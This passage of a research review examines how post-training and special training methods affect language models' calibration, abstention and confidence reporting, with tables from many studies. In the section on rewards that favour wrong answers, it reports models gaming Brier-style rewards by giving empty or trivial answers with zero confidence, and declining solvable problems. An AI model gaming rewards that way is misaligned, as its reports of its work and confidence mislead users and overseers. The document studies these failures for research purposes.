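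Supervised fine-tuning can do less harm to calibration if it uses label smoothing, which trains the model to give the next token in the training text slightly less than 100% probability and to spread the rest over the other tokens. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that label smoothing lowered calibration error for every combination of model and dataset tried, with little loss of accuracy.

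### The cost of rewarding only right answers

On mathematics and code, developers can train models without raters because a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. Under that rule, a guess never earns less than "I don't know". *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured how this affects abstention in four small models trained on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but that reply never earned a reward.

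They then asked the models questions with no answer. Some were mathematics problems missing essential information, and others were factual questions such as where all aliens are located. All four models abstained less often than before the training. For example, the assistant version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters declined 30% of one set of unanswerable mathematics problems before the training and 8% after it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found lower abstention in reasoning models, but here the training is known.

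Next, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini model wrote these versions by deleting key information or making it vague. Two of the researchers judged about 87% of a sample to be correct, so some of the "unanswerable" problems probably had answers. The table shows how often each model declined after each kind of training.

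| Model | Mathematics, ordinary training | Mathematics, 10% unanswerable | Factual, ordinary training | Factual, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, base | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, assistant | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, assistant | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion, base | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The smallest model hardly responded at a 10% share but learned to decline at 30%. The change in the other three went far beyond repairing the damage. Before any reinforcement learning, the models declined at most about a fifth of the unanswerable questions on average, and afterwards those three declined most of them. Pretraining had not produced that behaviour, so this part of the result favours the claim that it must be taught.

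In exchange, the models lost some accuracy on solvable problems. Most losses were five percentage points or less, but the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on one set of competition problems. Accuracy is only an indirect check on selectivity, because it doesn't change when a model declines a problem it would otherwise have got wrong. On the hardest test, the Qwen models solved only about a quarter of the problems with either kind of training, and Shi and colleagues do not report how many of the rest the models declined and how many they guessed.

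### One model trained in three ways

To separate the effects of different kinds of training, Li, Du and colleagues (*Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, 2026) trained three new versions of one assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mixture of mathematics problems.

- **Supervised fine-tuning** used worked solutions by a larger reasoning model, keeping only those with the right final answer.
- **Reinforcement learning** let the model write its own solutions and rewarded right final answers.
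- **Distillation** also let the model write its own solutions, but the larger model then supplied the probabilities it would have given to each token, and the smaller one learned to match them.

Li and colleagues measured the model's confidence by how strongly its probabilities concentrated on a few possible next tokens before it had written anything. They tested whether this measure separated the problems the model would solve from those it would not. A problem counted as solved if the model's most common answer over many attempts was right.

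They also tested confidence after the reasoning. For each problem, they took 256 complete solutions and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the 10% that had the highest average confidence. If confidence tracks correctness, the second vote should do better. The figures are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of the most confident 10% |
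|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

An AUROC of 0.320 is worse than guessing. Before it started to reason, the reinforcement-learning version tended to be more confident on the problems it would go on to fail. The signal still carries information, because reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than any other version scored. The effect was strong on the one large test, which has 500 problems (0.255). The other three tests have only 30 or 40 problems each, so their figures are noisy. The signal is also strange, because the first word of a solution is seldom part of the answer, and reinforcement learning may simply have given the model fixed opening phrases.

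The order changes after complete reasoning. Using confidence to choose answers improved the reinforcement-learning version's results by 5.4 percentage points but worsened those of the supervised and distilled versions. To find out why, Li and colleagues traced confidence through the solutions. In the reinforcement-learning version, right and wrong solutions had similar confidence at the start, then diverged once the model had settled on an approach. In the distilled version, wrong solutions ended with higher confidence than right ones.

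Rewarding only the final answer does not train the model to keep its probabilities informative at the start of a solution, so it is not surprising that they stopped indicating correctness there. The information about correctness appeared later in the solution, which is the result that matters for the damage claim. However, the model had already been trained as an assistant before the experiment, so we cannot tell from these figures what happened to the base model's abilities. The sample is also narrow, since it covers one 7-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems.

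### How much post-training destroys

The main contrary evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* found that the post-trained versions had better ECE and AUROC than their base models, whether the researchers used token probabilities, stated confidence or hedging. Yet both Qwen3 models in the MMLU comparison became much worse calibrated after post-training. The MMLU comparison used the probability of a single letter, whereas the other study used whole written responses in a fixed format, which base models handle badly. Müller and colleagues left base models out of their own long-answer tests for that reason. Some of the gain therefore comes from following instructions about how to report confidence, which is still useful because users see only the text.

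Token probabilities and stated confidence can move in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also tested how likely each model rated every answer option to be right, including the wrong ones. Switching the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant from the exam-style prompt to the chat format improved the ECE of P(True), which comes from token probabilities, from 0.234 to 0.194, but worsened the ECE of the percentages the model wrote from 0.584 to 0.676. OpenAI's gpt-oss models show a similar split in tests by Müller and colleagues. Their letter probabilities collapsed onto one option, but on the hardest questions their stated confidence tracked correctness better than that of other models. A study that measures only one signal can therefore find damage or improvement depending on which signal it uses.

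Some of the overconfidence also disappears without retraining. The assistants were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the identical answer presented in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for written percentages and 27 for verbal labels such as "high". Presenting the answer as the user's lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method. Because changing only who gives the answer reduces the error, that part of the overconfidence probably doesn't come from lost knowledge.

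Asking an assistant the same question many times is a more direct way to check whether it still carries information about its errors. Müller and colleagues, who tested only post-trained models, found that consistency across repeated answers was the only one of four signals to give well-calibrated confidence for long scientific answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many assistants were overconfident on much the same kind of signal. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Müller and colleagues mainly compared signals by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even when a model is overconfident throughout. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the answers of Llama 2's chat version depended more on a question's phrasing than the base model's did. Rephrasing a question may therefore reveal some of the doubt missing from an assistant's probabilities.

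The claim that post-training damages calibration also tends to overstate how well calibrated base models are. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model can be calibrated over the meaning of its answers only if it can predict, before writing the first word, how its answers will be distributed. They found that base models of every size, even below a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they became underconfident. For example, if 20 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 30 scatter over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it is only 40%.

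"Destroys" is thus a fair word for what most post-training does to the probabilities of answer letters, but it is too strong for the effects on the ranking of answers and on abstention. Post-training worsens the ranking in some cases, as in the reinforcement-learning runs by Leng and colleagues, and improves it in others. The base models that Shi and colleagues trained rarely abstained to begin with.

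Post-training does not always damage calibration. Among reasoning models, the letter probabilities of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were as well calibrated as those of their base models or better, while the calibration of those of gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral collapsed. Müller and colleagues note that these differences follow the developer rather than model size or architecture. They suspect the training recipes, which they could not inspect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that so many recipes do harm because developers tune for accuracy and generally do not measure calibration, so they do not see when it gets worse.

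## Experiments that train models to know their limits

Since 2022, researchers have trained models specifically to judge their own answers. These experiments directly test the claim that epistemic humility must be trained, because they measure what such training improves and what it makes worse. They also help test whether humility emerges with scale, because if a small model with this training judges its answers better than a larger model without it, size alone does not supply the ability.

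### Learning from graded answers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write a confidence such as "61%" after its answers to arithmetic questions. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3 and people find different problems hard, so the model could not do well by copying human expressions of doubt. They built the training data from GPT-3's own record:

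1. Lin and colleagues sorted questions into narrow types, for example by the operation and the number of digits.
2. GPT-3 answered 100 questions of each type, about 10,000 in all.
3. The share it got right became the confidence label for every answer of that type.
4. Fine-tuning then taught GPT-3 to write this label after the question and answer.

The labels are crude. If GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong, even "10 × 10 = 100" gets a low confidence label. The training did not change the model's answers, so it did not reduce accuracy.

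After being trained to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions, GPT-3 was tested on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. These were much easier for it, with a median accuracy of 65%, against 21% in training. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for its token probabilities and 0.341 for a fixed confidence fitted to the training questions. On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than the fixed confidence (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104). GPT-3 had therefore learned something useful about its errors, but its stated confidence was not reliably better than simpler signals.

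Putting 50 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning gave almost the same calibration. A model that needs so few examples probably already had much of the judgement and was learning how to report it.

Kapoor and colleagues graded individual answers instead of types of question. They took six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, collected answers to about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, marked each one right or wrong, and trained an estimator of whether an answer was right. They tried three designs:

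- A small classifier read the last layer of the unchanged model.
- The same classifier sat on top of a model with small trainable additions, which could alter its internal processing.
- The altered model answered a written question about whether the answer was correct, and its token probabilities gave the confidence.

The last design worked best. The classifier on the unchanged model beat prompting on multiple-choice questions but performed poorly when the model had to write its own answer. About 1,000 graded examples were almost as useful as 20,000, and gains slowed after about 5,000.

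Kapoor and colleagues had to add a training penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. The penalty reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but hardly changed AUROC (70.2% without it, 71.6% with it). Training without the penalty could therefore badly distort the model's confidence levels while leaving its ranking of answers nearly intact.

As in Lin's experiment, accuracy did not drop, because the original model still wrote the answers. But a developer has to switch between two sets of weights, one for answering and one for estimating confidence. In a small study with 181 participants, people paired with a 7-billion-parameter model relied more on its answers when the trained estimator assigned those answers high confidence, and they largely ignored random scores. The estimator's scores helped the weakest participants most but did little to improve average accuracy.

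### Labelling the questions a model gets wrong

A simple way to teach a model to abstain is to add statements of uncertainty to its training answers. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set once, then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning omits these sentences, so it trains the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer.

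The tuned models answered fewer questions and were right more often on the ones they did answer. The original models also did well on those questions, which means the tuned models were choosing questions whose answers they had learned in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of R-Tuning that chose the labels without using the correct answers. They had the model answer each question ten times and labeled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "I am unsure". This version generally ranked answers better than the one that used the correct answers. At least part of what R-Tuning teaches is therefore how to express uncertainty that already shows in the variation of the model's answers.

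The labels reflect what the model knew before training, but training changes what it knows, so by the end of training the model may be able to answer a question marked "unsure." Kapoor and colleagues point out the same weakness in any single model that both answers questions and estimates its own uncertainty.

### Why a Brier reward makes honest confidence optimal

Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels, because it scores the answer and the confidence that the model has just produced. In the method of Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and then writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

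reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The average score is p² − (q − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is right and q is the confidence the model writes. Changing q doesn't affect p², so the model scores best when q equals p. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, writing "70%" scores 0.49 on average, "50%" scores 0.45 and "100%" scores 0.40. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when honest confidence gets the best average score. The ordinary reward for correctness averages 0.70 for this answer whatever confidence the model writes, so it gives the model no incentive to report its confidence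 honestly.

The formula also rewards accuracy. A model that reports its confidence honestly earns an average of p², so if it is choosing between an answer that is 70% likely to be correct and one that is 30% likely, the first earns 0.49 and the second 0.09.

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two passages. They removed one of the necessary passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained separate versions on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares the models on each subject.

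| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that judges the answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

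With the correctness reward alone, the model gave a confidence close to 100% for nearly every answer. Adding the Brier reward fixed this and also made the confidence informative about which answers were wrong. Accuracy fell by less than one point.

On HotpotQA, however, the answer-token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for stated confidence under the Brier reward, so the new reward mostly moved an existing signal into the text, where users can see it. The training added more in mathematics, where token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52. Fine-tuning on just 500 written analyses of uncertainty before reinforcement learning raised the AUROC for mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78.

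Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze possible errors lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model kept an ECE of 0.09 even without writing the analysis, which shortened its output by more than half.

The size of the benefit varies between models. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.23 with the Brier reward, down from 0.36 with the correctness reward, and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58. OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, ended with an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.58.

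### Rewards that favour wrong answers

The correctness term has to be large enough to stop a model from giving a useless answer with zero confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards have this loophole. The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt under four schemes. The last one replaces the Brier score with the log score, which penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

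| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and twice Brier | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |

A wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0 in every column, so it beats an honest attempt wherever the figure is negative. With the Brier score alone, the figure is always negative. With twice the Brier score, it is negative when the chance of being right is below 50%, and with the log score, when that chance is below about 65%.

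In the extreme case, Damani and colleagues rewarded only the Brier score over the whole response. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy was zero. Tan and colleagues showed that the loophole also matters when correct answers are rewarded. They trained models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters and split the test questions by difficulty. On a version of HotpotQA with missing passages, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained only for correctness correctly answered 63% of easy questions, 43% of medium ones and 21% of hard ones. When they added twice the Brier score to the reward, these fell to 53%, 23% and 10%. The proportional loss was greatest on the hard questions, as expected from the table.

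The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty on one set of mathematics problems but barely reduced it on another. Tan and colleagues do not yet know why. With a single Brier term, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training throughout, usually within two percentage points.

Some of this behaviour looks like abstention. The 3-billion-parameter model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0, which the grader marked as wrong. A reward with twice the Brier score effectively favours declining when the chance of being right is below 50%, which some users would want. But a model that declines a problem also gets no practice at solving it, and the model gave up even on mathematics problems it could have solved about half the time.

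Tan and colleagues connect these rewards to the exams with stated confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A model that states 60% confidence can be treated as answering in every exam with a threshold below 60% and declining in the rest. The model's total score over all thresholds is then a reward for stated confidence that has no loophole. The correctness and Brier reward is one such total, which gives low thresholds more weight than high ones. Weighting all thresholds equally penalises overconfidence more heavily, and models trained this way tended to be less confident.

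Other researchers reward abstention directly, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate score for "I don't know". Shi and colleagues' experiment with unanswerable mathematics problems showed that rewarding this reply can make models decline much more often. When Damani and colleagues gave 0.5 points for abstaining, accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.1%, but AUROC reached only 0.61 and ECE was 0.31. This fixed credit teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half. The test was somewhat unfair to the method, since the researchers had to forbid abstention to get a confidence for every question.

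A fixed credit for "I don't know" also becomes a problem as a model learns. Early in training, when most attempts fail, that reply earns the highest average reward on almost every question. *UCPO* (2026) adjusts the credit during training to match the model's progress and each question's difficulty. It also normalises the rewards for definite and uncertain responses separately, so that one kind does not distort learning from the other. The method improved reliability and calibration in mathematics and general tasks.

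### Taking the facts out of pretraining

These methods all start from a pretrained model, but Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining text itself in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They used a program to replace the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184, keeping the same placeholder for repeated mentions within a document. They then trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one of each pair on the ordinary text and the other on the altered text. The program missed about 13% of names, but the replacements still suppressed most recall. On one set of factual questions, asked without a passage to consult, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text answered 40% and its counterpart answered 4%.

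The altered models did better when the answer was in a passage supplied with the question. This table shows their confidence, measured by the probability of the first token of the answer, after pretraining on different amounts of text.

| Pretraining text | ECE, ordinary | ECE, names removed | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion tokens | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.742 | 0.781 |
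| 10 billion tokens | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.756 | 0.795 |
| 20 billion tokens | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.768 | 0.806 |

Removing names from the text raised AUROC by about 0.04 each time, while using eight times as much ordinary text raised it by less than 0.03. Randomly masking words or corrupting the text in other ways helped only slightly, which suggests that the gain came from removing names specifically.

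When given a search tool, the altered models were also more likely to use it. On one set of real search questions, they searched 56% of the time, compared with 41% for the ordinary models, and 13% of their answers lacked support in the evidence, compared with 22%. This kind of humility is useful, but it is easier than judging an ordinary model's memory, because a model that remembers almost no facts only needs to judge whether the passage contains the answer. The method avoids the knowledge boundary more than it teaches a model to find it. The corpus of 20 billion tokens is also tiny by current standards.

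### Changing only the prompt

If a model already has good judgement and lacks only a reason to use it, a prompt might supply the reason. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on existing assistants without further training. The prompt includes an instruction to state confidence in each answer and a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also lists five principles, including truthfulness and not making assumptions without evidence.

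When a model declined to answer, the researchers asked again and required its best guess, to see whether it had declined questions it would have got wrong. The table shows results on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, with right and wrong answers given as shares of all questions.

| Model | Right, plain prompt | Right, I-CALM | Wrong, plain prompt | Wrong, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
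| GPT-5 mini | 45% | 36% | 52% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56% | 48% | 44% | 23% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 31% | 22% | 66% | 23% |

GPT-5 mini went from answering 97% of the questions to answering 56%. It gave about a fifth fewer right answers and over three fifths fewer wrong ones, so it was declining selectively. Merely permitting the models to write "I don't know" had much less predictable effects, and Llama 3 then answered 0.2% of the questions.

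Most of the selectivity seems to come from confidence the models could already report. Zong and colleagues compared the full prompt with a simpler method that asks the model how confident it is in each answer and keeps the same number of answers, choosing the most confident. For GPT-5 mini, 32% of the answers kept by the simpler method were wrong, against 36% with the full prompt. The two methods did about equally well for Gemini, and Llama 3 did better with the full prompt (52% wrong, against 57%).

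The models also did not follow the arithmetic of the scoring. With these points, answering is the better choice only when the chance of being right exceeds 70%. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points should raise that threshold to 99%, but in a separate set of runs with GPT-5 mini, the share of answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points should stop the model from answering at all, but it still answered about two thirds of the questions it would have got right. The prompt changed the model's general willingness to decline but gave little fine control over how confident it had to be to answer.

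A developer who wants such control can set the threshold outside the model. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of graded questions to choose a threshold for a model's uncertainty. This gives statistical guarantees about how often the model will answer and how often those answers will be right. The answers that passed the threshold were right 75% of the time on average across six datasets.

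### Does training help larger models more?

Small trained models sometimes beat larger untrained ones. On open-ended questions, Kapoor and colleagues' weakest trained model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, separated its right and wrong answers better than any stronger open model they prompted for confidence. The small model trained for *Abstain-R1* also performed comparably to much larger models at declining to answer.

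R-Tuning gives the most direct evidence on whether the benefit grows with model size. Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the accuracy of those above each cut-off. The score rises with both accuracy and better ranking. The table shows how many points R-Tuning gained over ordinary fine-tuning on ParaRel, a test of factual recall, and on MMLU. "Other topics" are those not in the training set.

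| Test | 3 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained topics | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| ParaRel, other topics | +1.0 | −3.5 | +13.2 |
| MMLU, trained topics | +0.8 | +0.9 | +16.9 |
| MMLU, other topics | −1.3 | +2.3 | +10.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method scales well. R-Tuning's advantage does jump at 13 billion parameters, but much of the jump comes from a sharp drop in the scores from ordinary fine-tuning. Those scores fell from 58.2 with 7 billion parameters to 51.9 with 13 billion on MMLU's trained topics, and from 78.1 to 64.1 on ParaRel's other topics, although the larger model should have known more. R-Tuning may have protected the larger model from damage as much as it taught it anything. The smallest model also came from a different project, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

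P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues' trained estimate of whether a model can answer a question, improved with model size. In Cohen and colleagues' models, however, removing names raised the accuracy of the answers the models chose to give by 16 to 19 percentage points, with no steady trend between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. The smallest altered model was right on 53% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 46% for the largest ordinary model, but it gave only half as many right answers.

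The experiments with confidence rewards cannot settle whether humility emerges with scale, because they cover only models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters and do not compare several sizes from one family. Lin and colleagues tested models of different sizes, but the smaller ones were so bad at arithmetic that writing "0%" after every answer would have been reasonably well calibrated. Larger models may also be better at finding loopholes in a reward. Damani and colleagues suspect that whether a flawed reward leads to useless answers depends on model size as well as data, so a reward that looks safe at 7 billion parameters would need testing again on a much larger model.

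## Whether trained confidence carries over to new subjects

A model trained on graded answers might learn to recognize signs that it knows an answer, or it might learn only which subjects it tends to get wrong. These are hard to tell apart on questions like those in the training set. Suppose a model gets 80% of chemistry questions and 40% of law questions right. If training teaches it to report 80% on every chemistry question and 40% on every law question, its ECE is 0, and its AUROC is 0.71 on an even mix of the two subjects. But it cannot tell which of its chemistry answers are more likely to be right, and the error rates it learned don't show how confident it should be about history, which was not in the training set. Testing the model on unfamiliar subjects is a good way to find out which it has learned.

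### Ten models predicting their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested whether trained confidence carries over to new topics in ten open models. They used five datasets of multiple-choice questions, one on medicine and two each on academic subjects (from MMLU-Pro) and arithmetic, with either four or ten options per question. Each model trained on about 90% of a dataset and was tested on the rest, with no topic in both parts. In medicine, for example, the training questions covered topics such as surgery and pharmacology, and the test questions covered ophthalmology, physiology and the skin. The researchers chose the topics so that models were about equally accurate on both parts, because a change in difficulty could otherwise look like a failure to transfer.

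The model had to estimate its chance of being right before answering. The true chance is easy to compute, since the network gives each option a probability, and the probability of the correct option is the model's accuracy on that question. Yax and colleagues also computed output consistency from the same probabilities:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities) / ln(number of options)

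This is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. The formula does not depend on which option is correct. Here are three cases for a question whose correct answer is A.

| Probability of A | B | C | D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

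A confidence score that tracks how consistently a model answers is just as high when the model reliably picks the wrong option as when it reliably picks the right one.

Before training, the confidence percentages the models wrote correlated at only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation on held-out topics was 0.73, and it improved for every model and dataset. This comparison overstates how much the models learned from training, because the researchers read the trained estimates from an extra output on the network, not from written text.

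### Medicine and arithmetic

On the medical test, the trained confidence of Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with output consistency. Its confidence was about right on questions it nearly always answered correctly, but far too high on many questions where it reliably picked a wrong option. Its estimates also never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing, although its accuracy was below that on many questions.

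Two quantities that both correlate strongly with a third must also correlate with each other. Here the smallest possible correlation between consistency and accuracy is

0.94 × 0.81 − √((1 − 0.94²)(1 − 0.81²)) = 0.56

Both quantities come from the model before this training, so the concentration of its answers was already a much better guide to its accuracy than the percentages untrained models wrote.

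The pattern reversed on arithmetic with four options. The same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), so confidence was low even on problems where the model reliably chose a wrong answer. The held-out topic, multiplication by a one-digit number, was new but similar to the training set, which included harder multiplication as well as addition and subtraction with numbers of the same size. The model had not just memorised its average score, since its accuracy was 56% on the training topics and 45% on the test.

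To see whether arithmetic made the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic had confidence that followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but followed consistency more closely on academic and medical ones. For models trained on academic or medical questions, confidence followed consistency more closely on all five datasets. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). That trend depends heavily on arithmetic. In a version that read confidence from the middle of the network, confidence no longer followed accuracy much better than consistency on arithmetic, and the correlation fell to 0.07.

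### What was there before training

The model's confidence began to follow the consistency of its answers early in training and continued to do so. For academic and medical subjects, confidence later came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on held-out topics. The model seems to have memorised its past mistakes.

This result weakens the claim that humility must be taught, because the part of the training that carried over to new subjects relied on a signal the models already had and quickly learned to report. Training added some ability to detect confident errors, but only on questions close to the training ones. The result gives little more support to the view that pretraining supplies the ability, since the signal from pretraining fails on confident errors, where users most need a warning. Yax and colleagues argue that this failure may be unavoidable. A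 model can hold a false belief from its training text as firmly as a true one, and the two need not differ inside the model.

The experiment covers only small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning first. Reasoning could reveal that a confident first answer conflicts with something else the model has learned.

Confidence training that includes reasoning carries over in some cases. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before and after reasoning through mathematics problems. Their calibration also improved on graduate-level science questions and trivia, though SimpleQA's hard factual questions were a more extreme test. Better calibration is weaker evidence of transfer than better discrimination. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which trained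 confidence estimates on models' internal activations, found that gains carried over between similar datasets but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

Confident errors matter more as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to every question a model got wrong, and called an error consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. In the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. If this holds for the biggest models, making models larger mostly removes the errors that are easiest to detect.

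The researchers then tested how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on science questions. The classifiers are small networks that read the model's internal activations.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Consistency across samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
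| Classifier trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Classifier trained on trivia, plus one reading a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The 0.46 is expected because the researchers selected these errors for their consistency. The drop in the other rows is more informative, and it is larger for the classifier trained on a different subject. Adding a second model helped because models tend to make different consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made consistent errors.

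Post-training may make such errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and assistant versions of five models on about 22,000 factual questions. The assistants gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a probability of at least 95%. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each of those questions, 68.4% of the errors were repeated as the same false name. A measure of consistency had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in assistants. The researchers describe resampling only the near-certain errors, on which consistency should do worst. This may explain why Müller and colleagues, who did not restrict their tests this way, found consistency the most reliable signal in assistants.

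### Predicting one's own errors and another model's

If a model has private knowledge of its limits, it should predict its own errors better than another model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (70 billion) to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU questions. When they saw only the question, they predicted either model's success about equally well. When they also saw the answer, Qwen predicted both models' success better, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. A smaller model trained on the records of eight models also predicted the success of unfamiliar models well, but it did less well on new datasets.

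Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out a flaw in such comparisons. Models mostly get the same questions right and wrong, so one model's record predicts another's well. They therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There, classifiers reading a model's own activations had a small advantage (about 5%) on factual questions and none in mathematics. Models seem to have a little private knowledge of what they remember.

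Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, applied a similar idea to a single model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, at different points in its pretraining. They reused an early snapshot's confidence scores, unchanged, for later snapshots. On trivia, the reused scores had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the later snapshots' own output consistency. A confidence measure can therefore achieve most of a good score without any information about what the current model knows.

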